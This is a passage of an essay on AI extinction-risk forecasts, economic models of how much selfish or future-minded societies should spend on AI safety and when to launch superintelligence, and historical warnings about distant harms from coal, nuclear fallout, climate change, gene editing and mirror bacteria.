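Most published forecasts put the danger closer than warnings that mention children and grandchildren make it sound. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists expected arrival dates for transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The earliest date, 2027, comes from two forecasts made in 2024 and 2025. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2032 in April 2026, two models give 2033 and 2040, and a survey of AI researchers gives 2047. The table shows how old four people alive today would be in those years and in 2050.

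| Year | Aged 8 today | Aged 27 today | Aged 40 today | Aged 78 today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9 | 28 | 41 | 79 |
| 2032 | 14 | 33 | 46 | 84 |
| 2033 | 15 | 34 | 47 | 85 |
| 2040 | 22 | 41 | 54 | 92 |
| 2047 | 29 | 48 | 61 | 99 |
| 2050 | 32 | 51 | 64 | 102 |

These dates are for the technology, and a catastrophe might come later or never. Growiec and Prettner note that extinction could follow an AI takeover immediately, or only after the risk had built up unnoticed.

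The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, tracks an earlier milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that their timelines had become slightly shorter by August.

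The late dates in the table may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that both AI experts and superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, had expected slower progress. This doesn't prove that 2047 is too late, because progress could still stall.

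If these forecasts are roughly right, the harm would reach people alive today as well as their descendants. Even if nothing went wrong until 2050, someone who is 40 today would be 64 and could lose twenty years of life. Fear for their own lives could therefore explain why most of these people warn about AI, including Jacob Coxon, who is 27. It could even explain Hinton's warnings if he expects the worst by 2032, when he would be 84, but it explains them poorly if he expects it in 2047, when he would be 99.

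### What a selfish society would spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much a society should spend on reducing the risk from AI if its members care only about their own lives. He begins with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. He admits that the comparison is loose and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount.

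American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worthwhile. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. But she can spread the payments out, because the benefit lasts the rest of her life. If the danger comes within ten or twenty years, paying 5% to 10% of income a year could be reasonable, provided the money reduces the risk.

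Jones's model has one person stand for the whole population. She divides her income between consumption, c, and safety, x. After about ten years, either everyone dies or everyone lives on. She chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where u(c) is her satisfaction from consuming c, δ(x) is the risk of extinction if she spends x, V is the value of the rest of her life if she survives, and β reduces that value because it comes later. She should increase x until another dollar of safety adds only as much to her expected future as it takes from her life now. Jones rewrites this condition as

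s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of her remaining life measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1% and an η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so she should spend about 1.8% of her income on safety.

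Jones considers those figures cautious. In his baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1% if society spends nothing, half of that risk is preventable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the preventable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best annual spending falls to 5.9% of GDP if only a fifth of the risk is preventable, or to 8.3% if a life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million.

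Nobody knows the right values, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from plausible ranges, including a risk between 0% and 2%. He then repeated the simulations for a society with some concern for future generations. He counted only as many future people as there are people today, and valued each of their whole lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old.

| | Selfish society | Modest concern for future generations |
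|---|---|---|
| Best spending in the baseline case | 15.8% of GDP | 29.5% of GDP |
| Average across simulations | 8.1% of GDP | 18.4% of GDP |
| Simulations in which it is best to spend nothing | 33.1% | 15.0% |
| Simulations in which it is best to spend at least 1% | 65.1% | 84.2% |

Concern for future generations roughly doubles the spending, but there is usually a case for spending even without it. This weakens the claim that only longtermists have reason to take the risk seriously.

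A third of the selfish simulations still give zero. According to Jones's approximate rule, a society should spend nothing if

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the share of the preventable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years before the danger comes, and W is what removing all the preventable risk would be worth, as a fraction of a year's GDP. In the baseline case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. In other words, if everyone spends one dollar, each of them gets safety worth about three. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product is only 0.3 and the money would be wasted. Jones's argument therefore won't move anyone who thinks the danger is that small.

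Jones doesn't discuss what the rule also implies about age. His average American is 40 and expects to live another 40 years, and she will have 30 left when the danger comes. He reduces the value of her life in proportion to the years she has left, so if 30 remaining years give a product of 3, ten give a product of 1. A selfish society in which everyone had less than about 20 years to live should therefore spend nothing on AI safety in the baseline case.

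But Jones's modest concern for future generations adds 6 to the product, and this part doesn't depend on how long the people paying expect to live. A society of 78-year-olds who all expected to die within ten years should still spend a great deal if they had this concern, entirely for the welfare of later people.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion using the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies use for road safety. They consider nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI. Relying mainly on published estimates, they estimate that the average American has about a 1% risk of dying in one of these catastrophes within a decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

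They propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume these would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American's risk of death would fall by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that is equivalent to saving 181,500 lives. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About $517 billion of this benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. The measures would therefore cost each American about $1,200 and give those alive today an average benefit of nearly $1,600, even if nobody born later counts.

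Shulman and Thornley chose cautious numbers. With the numbers they find more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. However, they allot at most $10 billion of the money to AI and most of the rest to preventing pandemics. Their total is therefore better evidence that selfish people should want protection from catastrophes in general than that they should want to spend a particular amount on AI.

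### Why one selfish person would leave it to others

Shulman and Thornley write that "even entirely self-interested Americans have reason to hope" that their government does more. Hoping is free, but campaigning isn't.

Safety from extinction is a public good, so a selfish person would rather let others pay for it. Jones avoids this problem by having everyone pay together. In his baseline case, a dollar from every American gives each of them about three dollars' worth of safety. If one American spends a dollar and the other 330 million spend nothing, she gets back about a hundred-millionth of a dollar. Anyone acting alone would therefore do better to keep the money, although everyone would be better off if they all paid.

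Governments usually solve this problem with taxes, and Jones asks whether they should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. But somebody has to persuade the government to introduce the tax, and a selfish person would rather leave that to others too.

A person can have far more influence by warning than by spending her own money, because she may persuade a government to spend everyone's. Even so, she may benefit little herself. The next table extends the earlier example of a warner who gives up $100,000. Each life is again worth $10 million, and influence means how much a person's warning reduces the risk of extinction.

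| Whose lives the warner counts | Value of a warning that cuts the risk by 1 in a million | Value of a warning that cuts the risk by 1 in 10,000 | Influence that would justify giving up $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her own | $10 | $1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Her own and three grandchildren's | $40 | $4,000 | 1 in 400 |
| All 8 billion people's equally | $80 billion | $8 trillion | 1 in 800 billion |

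These levels of influence are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones. The larger one might fit a public figure who advises presidents and prime ministers. Saving her own life would then be a good enough reason to give an interview, but not to resign from a well-paid job. For a head of government who could reduce the risk by a full percentage point, the reduction would be worth $100,000 even if he cared about nobody else, so self-interest might be enough to make him act.

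Three grandchildren make little difference. Many grandparents would say they value a grandchild's life more than their own. But even if the warner gives each grandchild ten times the weight she gives herself, a one-in-a-million reduction in risk is worth only $310 to her, because her influence is so small.

For an old person, though, grandchildren make up nearly all of the personal stake. Suppose that a famous man of 78 can reduce the risk by 1 in 10,000 by warning about it, has a one-in-five chance of living until the danger comes, and would then have only $1 million worth of life left to lose. His warning is worth $20 to him for his own sake and $3,000 for the sake of his three grandchildren. If he gives up a month of his retirement to make it, he is probably not doing it to save himself.

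### Why a selfish old person might want AI sooner

So far, this section has considered only how AI might shorten people's lives. But AI might also cure diseases and slow ageing, which would give someone who fears death a reason to want AI developed sooner.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) explores this possibility from a person-affecting view. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that some opponents make. The illness in his analogy is ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people every day.

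In his simplest model, people must choose between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies immediately. Launching increases a person's life expectancy if the risk of this is below

1 − L₀ / L₁

where L₀ is the number of years she can expect to live without superintelligence and L₁ is the number she can expect if the launch succeeds. Bostrom sets L₀ at 40, because global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median person is a little over 30. He sets L₁ at 1,400, which is how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. The threshold is then 97%. People who wanted only to maximise their expected years of life should accept almost any risk short of certain death.

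Age still matters if we assume lives much shorter than 1,400 years. Suppose that success would add only 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with 10 years left should then accept a risk of up to 67%, since 1 − 10/30 is about 0.67, while someone with 60 years left should accept only up to 25%. To make up for a 20% risk, the top of Hinton's range, success would have to add two and a half years to the first person's life and 15 years to the second's.

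Hinton was relieved to be old, but on Bostrom's assumptions a selfish man of his age should regret it, because he might die shortly before the cure arrives. If such a man thinks AI won't lengthen his life at all, however, he should oppose any risk of dying from it.

The choice between now and never is unrealistic, because many people who warn about AI want to build it later and more carefully. Bostrom therefore adds a model in which safety work reduces the risk every year, while people go on dying of other causes. The best time to wait is

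t = (1/r) × ln[ p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly rates of dying before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best not to wait.

We can extend Bostrom's calculation to different ages by changing m₀. In the table, we assume that safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year and that success brings 1,400 years of life.

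| Years the person expects to live without superintelligence | Best wait if the risk today is 20% | Best wait if the risk today is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 4 months |
| 40 | 8 months | 9 years |
| 60 | 4 years | 13 years |

If the chance of catastrophe is 50%, someone with 60 years left to live should want to wait 13 years before AI is launched, while someone with 10 years left should want to wait only a few months. Bostrom similarly concludes that the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch if they think only of themselves.

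Bostrom's more complicated models favour waiting somewhat longer. Few of us would toss a coin that either doubles our remaining years or kills us at once. This caution is a reason to wait, and so is caring less about distant years than near ones. Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to test. In many of these models, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing the system widely.

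He lists many ways in which a campaign for a pause could backfire. For example, if governments ignore it and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who gave the warning. Someone who wants to be heard later therefore has to consider when to speak as well as whether to speak at all.

Jones's results are compatible with Bostrom's, because Jones assumes that somebody will build AI and asks only how much to spend on making it safe. A selfish woman of 40 could consistently want the government to spend a tenth of GDP on AI safety and also want AI to arrive quickly. A selfish man of 78 would have less reason to want the spending, and even less reason to ask for delay.

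### Grandchildren and other objections

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an old person with a beloved grandchild may prefer a slower timeline than their own interests would suggest. Suppose a man has 10 years left and three grandchildren with 70 years each. Together they have 220 years left without superintelligence, or 300 if it succeeds and adds 20 years to each life. If he counts all their years equally with his own, the simple rule says he should accept a risk of up to 27%, compared with 67% if he counts only himself.

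Bostrom adds that young people also love their parents and grandparents and may want AI sooner for their sake. He concludes that concern for family might come to "roughly a wash" overall. That is plausible for a whole population, but it doesn't lessen the grandfather's own concern for his granddaughter's safety.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to the paper much more strongly, although he counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI. He finds it odd that Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism, now leaves out future generations. Bostrom is open about this and leaves the question for later work, but Haggstrom thinks an author is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially if policymakers might read it.

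He also complains that the paper reduces what people want to how long and how well they will live. He cares about future generations as well. He expects that if ordinary people were asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, they would find the question mad rather than answer "95%". He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and he is shocked that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

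Other readers made similar complaints online. Some said that people care about whether the world ends, and not only about how long they themselves live. Others thought that the paper is written from the point of view of a sick old person with no family, and that it gives too little weight to the chance that medicine will extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom does consider a large fall in ordinary death rates, and finds that it would make longer pauses worthwhile.

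One reader noticed that if a launch killed 97% of people and gave the other 3% an average of 1,400 years, average life expectancy would be 42 years, slightly better than 40. A purely selfish person who didn't know which group she would be in might take this deal, even though it would be monstrous as a policy.

These are good reasons not to base policy on the model alone, and Bostrom himself says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. But most of them concern things the model leaves out, which someone who fears only for himself would also ignore. If an old man believes that AI could soon cure ageing and still asks governments to slow it down, he is probably worried about more than his own death. If he doesn't expect a cure, we can't infer this, because he would lose nothing by a delay.

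### When the danger itself makes people impatient

Even people who care about their descendants may do less for them when they expect the world to end. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares two reasons for caring less about the future, the risk of dying before it comes and the risk of human extinction.

Let m be a person's chance of dying in a given year, and M the chance that humanity goes extinct in that year. A selfish person gives a benefit t years away a weight of [(1 − m) × (1 − M)]ᵗ, because she can enjoy it only if she avoids both until then. Someone who cares about her descendants as much as about herself also values benefits they would enjoy after her death. If births exactly replace deaths, her own mortality drops out and the weight is (1 − M)ᵗ. The risk of extinction remains because extinction would kill her descendants too.

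Suppose that m is 2% and there is no risk of extinction. A benefit 30 years away has a weight of 0.55 for a selfish person and 1 for one who cares about her descendants. If both come to believe that the extinction risk, M, is 1%, the weights fall to 0.40 and 0.74. The person who cares about her descendants still gives the future more weight than the selfish person does, but both weights have fallen by about a quarter. She is now less willing to plant an orchard for her grandchildren, because they may never exist to benefit from it.

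Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the threat of extinction, the weaker the incentive to invest in preventing it. They think this might help explain why governments spend so little on reducing such risks. It would also be a problem for anyone who warns about AI, because people who believed the warning would become more short-sighted.

But they allow an exception when people believe that a measure will reduce the risk, and this covers most of what AI's critics ask for. The chance that the world will end can be a sensible reason not to plant an orchard, but not a sensible reason to refuse to prevent that end. In Jones's model, where spending does reduce the risk, a selfish society spends more as the danger grows: 8.3% of GDP for a risk of 0.5%, 15.8% for 1% and 23.2% for 2%.

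The paradox is more convincing if other dangers would remain after an AI catastrophe was prevented. If those dangers posed a 1% risk of extinction every year, humanity could expect to last about another century, so preventing the catastrophe would save far fewer future lives than longtermists usually assume. The paradox also matters for measures that take decades to work, such as training a new generation of safety researchers, because people may doubt that there will be enough time.

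How people respond to a warning therefore depends partly on whether it comes with a remedy they believe in. If the warning convinces them that extinction is likely and that nothing can be done about it, it gives them a reason to spend their savings.

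## Earlier warnings about harm the warner would not live to see

If people acted only out of self-interest, they would rarely warn about harm that would come after their deaths, and those who did would gain in some other way. People warned about distant harm long before AI, over coal, nuclear fallout, the climate and biology, and some of these cases fit the prediction much better than others.

### Jevons on coal

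In April 1865, William Stanley Jevons, a 29-year-old tutor at a college in Manchester, published a book about how long Britain's coal would last. Coal powered most of British industry, and the country was using about 3.5% more of it every year. At that rate, consumption doubles every 20 years and grows 31-fold in a century.

Jevons, in *The Coal Question*, calculated that if Britain's coal consumption kept growing at the same rate for "rather more than a century", the average mine would be 4,000 feet deep and coal would cost far more than the best coal did in his day. Long before then, he thought, American manufacturers with cheaper coal would undercut British ones, and young people would have to emigrate or live in poverty. He didn't expect the mines to run out, and wrote in the preface that people might have to pay dearly for fuel but that it would "never be positively wanting".

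Jevons would have been about 140 by the end of that period. He drowned in 1882, aged 46. In the book, he wrote that those who "acknowledge their duty to posterity" would want to look ahead, and that an Englishman should feel an almost personal affection for his country's future.

Jevons had also hoped the book would make his name. According to *Frightening the ‘Landed Fogies’* (1991), he was disappointed by the response to his previous work, and in early 1864 he said that a good publication on coal "would draw a good deal of attention" and that he needed to write on popular subjects for the time being. When the book sold slowly, he and his publisher sent free copies to famous people, including the poet Tennyson and William Gladstone, the Chancellor of the Exchequer. By the time politicians took up the subject in April 1866, Jevons was applying for a professorship, and he told his sister that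 the more people mentioned his name, the better his chances would be. He got the job at the end of May, with a salary of about £300 a year.

Jevons probably cared about both posterity and his career. *When John Stuart Mill Cited William Stanley Jevons*, on socialscience.international, relates that after Mill praised his book on coal in Parliament, Jevons wrote a prayer in his journal asking God not to give him intellectual power without "an ever-present love of others". The journal was private, though people can flatter themselves in diaries too. His ambition helps explain why he chose coal, but it doesn't show that he disbelieved what he wrote about it.

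A critic of alarmists might object more to Jevons's view that "an overdrawn" statement of the danger is better than "weak reticence". He reasoned that if he was right, the sooner people knew the better, and if he was wrong, he would be among the first to rejoice. But this reasoning leaves out what people might give up because of a false alarm.

### Mill's answer to an old joke

Mill, a 59-year-old philosopher and new member of Parliament, spoke about coal on 17 April 1866, during a House of Commons debate on whether to abolish the malt tax. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he wanted to keep the revenue and use it to pay off the National Debt.

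Mill said people had excused themselves from repaying the national debt by assuming that later generations would be richer. But if Jevons was right, cheap coal would run out within three generations, and later generations would be less able to pay. Mill compared Britain to a man who inherits a mortgaged mine that will be exhausted in his lifetime. He said it would be dishonourable for the man to spend the proceeds on "riotous living" and leave the mortgage to his children.

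Mill then turned to the old joke about what posterity has ever done for us, and said it was "a great mistake" to think the answer was nothing. He argued that much of what we value, including free institutions, universities and the work of Newton and Shakespeare, exists because earlier people cared about those who would come after them, and that in this sense we owe all of it to posterity. He included people who only wanted posterity to remember them, an ambition he thought less pure but still noble.

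Mill argued that although we can't repay the dead directly, we can repay them by looking after the people who come next, whom they also cared about. He compared this to a practice he believed was Benjamin Franklin's, of lending money on the condition that the borrower repaid it by helping somebody else in need, who would then do the same. Mill concluded that what we inherited "is lent to us, Sir, not given".

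The first part of this answer is weaker than it sounds, because people not yet born can't have caused Newton to do anything. We benefited from other people's concern for posterity, which shows that such concern is useful but not that we owe posterity anything in return. The comparison with Franklin is better, because it seems unfair to accept something people meant for everyone who came after them and then use it all up. But an egoist could reply that he never agreed to Franklin's terms.

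In May a reader of The Spectator who signed himself J. M. M. pointed out that by Mill's reasoning the British also owed posterity the National Debt, since earlier statesmen had borrowed the money to win wars for the benefit of all later generations. He accepted that the government should consider posterity's interests, but thought posterity would be more grateful for healthy cities and educated children than for a small repayment. This is a good objection to Mill's remedy, though it doesn't refute the duty to posterity.

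Gladstone spent half of his budget speech that year on the debt and cited Jevons to support a plan to reduce it. The government also appointed a Royal Commission to investigate how much coal was left. The Spectator's *The Exhaustion of Coal* reported in 1871 that the commission had found about 146 billion tons. This would last 110 years if consumption kept growing at the same rate, 276 years if it grew by 3 million tons a year, and 360 years if growth per person gradually slowed. According to the article, no government had ever before looked more than a generation or two ahead.

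### Why the coal forecast failed

Jevons's growth rate implied that Britain would use 2.5 billion tons of coal in 1961. Consumption peaked at about 300 million tonnes in 1913 and had fallen to 200 million by 1961, according to the economist John Kay, and Britain was not poor or deserted by then.

Clark and Foster (2001), in *William Stanley Jevons and the Coal Question*, call Jevons "stunningly wrong" and say his chief mistake was to underestimate substitutes such as petroleum and hydroelectric power. The mistake is a little surprising, because Jevons had described how ironmakers switched from charcoal to coal when England was running out of trees.

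Some readers have defended Jevons. D. A. T.'s review of a later edition, *The Coal Question* (1906), pointed out that Jevons had used the enormous figures to show that such growth was impossible. He predicted instead that growth would slow noticeably within a century, and the reviewer found that it had already slowed, from 3.63% a year in the 1850s to 2.17% in the 1890s. Resilience's *Jevons' coal question* (2011) adds that rising mining costs and foreign competition helped cause the peak in 1913, much as he had expected.

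However, it was fairly safe to predict that 3.5% growth would slow at some point in a century. The book's alarming claim, that Britain would decline as coal became expensive, was wrong because other fuels became available. Jevons's concern for future generations did not help him predict what they would need.

It also didn't make him want to save coal. He thought laws restricting its use would do more harm than good, and described a choice between "brief but true greatness and longer continued mediocrity". Clark and Foster conclude that he chose greatness. Mill's remedy looks better today, because reducing the debt would have helped later taxpayers even though the coal forecast was wrong.

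### Sakharov counts the victims of fallout

In June 1958 Andrei Sakharov, a 37-year-old physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, published an estimate of how many people nuclear tests would harm. He focused mainly on carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that forms when neutrons from a nuclear explosion hit nitrogen in the air. Plants absorb it, people eat the plants, and some of the carbon decays inside their bodies. It takes more than 5,500 years for half of the carbon-14 to decay.

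Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, calculated the harm from one megaton, the energy of a million tons of TNT:

1. The explosion releases about 2.25 × 10²⁶ neutrons, nearly all of which produce carbon-14.
2. Cosmic rays also make carbon-14, and scientists had measured how much of it ends up in living things. This implied that each atom has a 2 × 10⁻²⁰ chance of decaying in any particular gram of carbon in living things, the air or water. The explosion therefore causes about 4.5 million decays per gram.
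3. Carbon makes up about 18% of the body. Given the energy of each decay, this comes to a dose of 0.00075 roentgens, a unit of radiation, summed over all the generations exposed to the carbon.
4. About 2% of babies have a hereditary disease. Sakharov attributed 5% of these cases to natural radiation, which gives a person about 10 roentgens over a lifetime. This makes the risk 0.02 × 0.05 / 10, or 1 in 10,000 per roentgen. He tripled it to include cancer and other effects.
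5. He assumed that the world's population would average 30 billion over the next few thousand years.

The number of victims per megaton is then

30 billion × 0.00075 × 0.0003 ≈ 6,750

or 6,600 with Sakharov's rounding. He spread them over about 8,000 years. Strontium and caesium, two other radioactive products of the explosions, increased the total to about 10,000. He put the tests up to then at 50 megatons, which meant 500,000 victims.

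The calculation assumes that harm is proportional to the dose, however small. If so, a tiny dose to billions of people does as much total harm as a large dose to a few. Regulators still commonly assume this, but it is hard to test at such low doses.

### How many of the victims were contemporaries?

According to Sakharov, the strontium and caesium would harm roughly 165,000 people in his own generation and the next, about a third of everyone harmed. He put the exposed population at 2.5 billion, so his own risk was around 1 in 15,000, which was a weak reason to argue with his government.

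The other 330,000 or so would be victims of carbon-14. Von Hippel (2022) explains in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* that there would be about 40 a year at first. Sakharov lived for another 31 years, so at that rate more than 99% of the victims would suffer after his death.

An economist who discounted these lives at 3% a year would count the 6,600 victims from each megaton as only about 28 people, and the case against testing would rest almost entirely on strontium and caesium. Sakharov counted every victim equally. He wrote that the moral problem lay partly in "the defenselessness of future generations against our acts", and partly in the fact that nobody could ever prove which deaths the tests had caused, so nobody could punish the crime.

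Some people compared nuclear tests to cars, which also kill. Sakharov answered that cars raise living standards and cause accidents only when someone is careless, whereas every test was certain to harm people. Others said natural radiation gives people a larger dose than the tests do. He replied that the two world wars had added less than 10% to the century's deaths, but that this didn't make war normal.

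The paper also had a political purpose. The American physicist Edward Teller was promoting a "clean" hydrogen bomb with little fallout, and carbon-14 was a good reason to doubt that any such bomb was clean. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests that March, so criticism of testing suited its government. Sakharov also hoped that a ban would reduce the danger of nuclear war, which threatened him and everyone he knew. The paper therefore does not prove that he cared mainly about people who would live thousands of years later.

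Sakharov gave better evidence when his own government planned a series of huge tests and he told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that they were not all necessary. According to von Hippel, Khrushchev answered that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. Sakharov kept his position, but he had risked it for a cause that no longer suited his government. The authorities removed him from secret work a decade later and sent him into internal exile in 1980, after he had become a prominent defender of human rights.

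He had more success urging his government to accept a compromise that would ban all tests except those underground. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed such a treaty in 1963.

### The estimate after six decades

By 1980, when atmospheric testing ended, the total yield had reached 440 megatons. Von Hippel scaled up Sakharov's estimate for carbon-14 to that total and got about 3 million victims. He then made his own estimate of between 1.3 and 5.2 million, using a United Nations figure for the total radiation dose and the US National Academies' estimates of cancer risk.

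The agreement is partly luck, because Sakharov assumed a population of 30 billion, while the United Nations assumes 10 billion, but he also underestimated the cancer risk, and the two differences roughly cancel out. The National Academies also put the risk of hereditary disease in the next generation at less than half his figure, and report no demonstrable hereditary harm from the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Most future victims would therefore get cancer from radioactive carbon in their own bodies, not a disease from inherited genetic damage. About half of these cancers would be fatal with today's treatment, and medicine may improve considerably over thousands of years.

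Nobody will be able to check the total, because a few million extra cases over thousands of years will be indistinguishable from all the other cancers.

### Pauling's petition

In January 1958, the American chemist Linus Pauling, aged 56, gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists calling for an international agreement to stop nuclear testing. The signatories warned that every test would harm the health of people alive and increase the number of seriously defective children in future generations. According to von Hippel, Pauling estimated later that year that the carbon-14 from 30 megatons of tests would cause 55,000 children to be born with gross physical or mental defects. This is about 1,800 per megaton, close to Sakharov's estimate of 2,200 cases of hereditary disease.

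Pauling at first suffered more for his warnings than Sakharov did. He gave up his post as head of chemistry at the California Institute of Technology in 1958, under pressure over his politics. Two years later a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of people who had helped collect the signatures. He refused, although he could have gone to prison for it. He received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1963, but he could hardly have expected it.

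The petition cites harm both to people alive at the time and to people born later, and either reason could have been enough to persuade a scientist to sign. Parents were particularly worried about strontium-90, which researchers had found in children's baby teeth. The public protests that helped bring about the treaty are therefore only weak evidence that people will campaign for those not yet born.

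### Two scientists who welcomed global warming

Burning fossil fuels has slightly reduced the harm from fallout, because it adds ordinary carbon to the air and dilutes the carbon-14. It also warms the planet, and the first scientists to calculate the warming saw little reason for alarm.

In 1896, aged 37, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the earth by 5 or 6°C. In *Worlds in the Making* (1908), he wrote that industry might change the atmosphere noticeably within a few centuries. He mentioned the common complaint that his generation was wasting coal without thinking of the future, but found some consolation in the prospect of a milder climate and better harvests for a growing population.

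Guy Callendar, a 40-year-old British steam engineer, argued in 1938 that the warming had already begun. He thought it would help northern farmers and indefinitely delay the return of "the deadly glaciers".

Both men had later generations in mind. Arrhenius was thinking about their harvests, and Callendar about the next ice age. They raised no alarm because they thought the change would be good for people. Concern for future generations leads someone to warn only if they also believe those generations are in danger. With a different forecast, the same concern can lead them to reassure people instead.

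Roger Revelle, an American oceanographer, was more cautious. In 1957, when he was 48, he and the chemist Hans Suess wrote that human beings were carrying out a "large scale geophysical experiment". They presented it partly as an opportunity to learn about the oceans and the weather, though the phrase sounds ominous today. Revelle helped start regular measurements of carbon dioxide. By 1965 he was leading a group of government advisers who reported that climate changes caused by rising carbon dioxide could be harmful.

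The NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that warming was already under way. But in *Storms of My Grandchildren* (2009), published when he was 68, he worried mostly about damage he would not live to see. He said he had returned to public campaigning because he didn't want his grandchildren to say one day that "Opa understood what was happening, but he did not make it clear". His reason combines love of his descendants with a wish for them to think well of him.

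Campaigning brought Hansen fame and prizes, but also several arrests at protests. He retired from NASA in 2013, partly to take part in lawsuits against the government. His granddaughter was one of 21 young people who brought one of these lawsuits in 2015, and he was the guardian of another plaintiff called "Future Generations". The courts eventually dismissed the case without deciding whether the government had wronged anyone.

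The world has warmed since 1988, though somewhat less than Hansen's middle scenario projected, mainly because some greenhouse gases increased more slowly than he assumed. This was partly because countries agreed to phase out the gases that destroy the ozone layer. Hansen claimed in his 2009 book that burning all the world's fossil fuels could eventually make the earth as uninhabitable as Venus, which most climate scientists consider far too pessimistic.

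### Editing people who do not exist yet

In most of these cases, the harm comes too late to hurt the warner. With heritable genome editing, the warner can't be a victim no matter when the harm comes. When doctors edit some of a patient's cells to treat a disease, the patient's children don't inherit the changes. But if they edit an embryo, the changes affect the person it becomes and can pass to that person's children.

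In March 2015, Edward Lanphier and four other scientists wrote in *Nature* that researchers should stop editing the DNA of human embryos. They warned of unpredictable effects on future generations and feared that a public outcry would hold back treatments for existing patients. Lanphier ran a company that was developing such treatments, so he had a business reason for warning as well as a moral one. That December, an international summit concluded that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing until it was safe and had broad public support.

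The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited human embryos despite earlier warnings, and announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from them. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a moratorium on heritable gene editing, perhaps for five years. They included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two pioneers of the editing method He Jiankui had used.

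In May 2025 three organisations representing cell and gene therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. This would protect children not yet born, as well as the field's reputation. Later that year at least two American start-ups announced that they were working on editing embryos.

The signatories gave up little, since most had no plans to edit embryos for pregnancies. A middle-aged scientist might also live to see an edited child fall ill, so the harm isn't necessarily distant. But the signatories' fear for themselves can't explain the warning. The non-identity problem doesn't weaken the warning much, because an edited embryo would probably have become the same person without the editing.

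### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Life on earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the reverse. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it. The scientists feared that such a bacterium could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

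Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it to be safe. Some of them had been working toward one themselves, including Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, who gave up her project to build a mirror cell.

Most of the authors could easily be alive in ten or twenty years, and a mirror bacterium could kill them as well as their grandchildren. So their warning isn't good evidence that people act for those who come after them. The same is true of warnings about AI from people who expect the danger within a decade or two. Adamala's decision, like Coxon's lost shares, is evidence only of sincerity.

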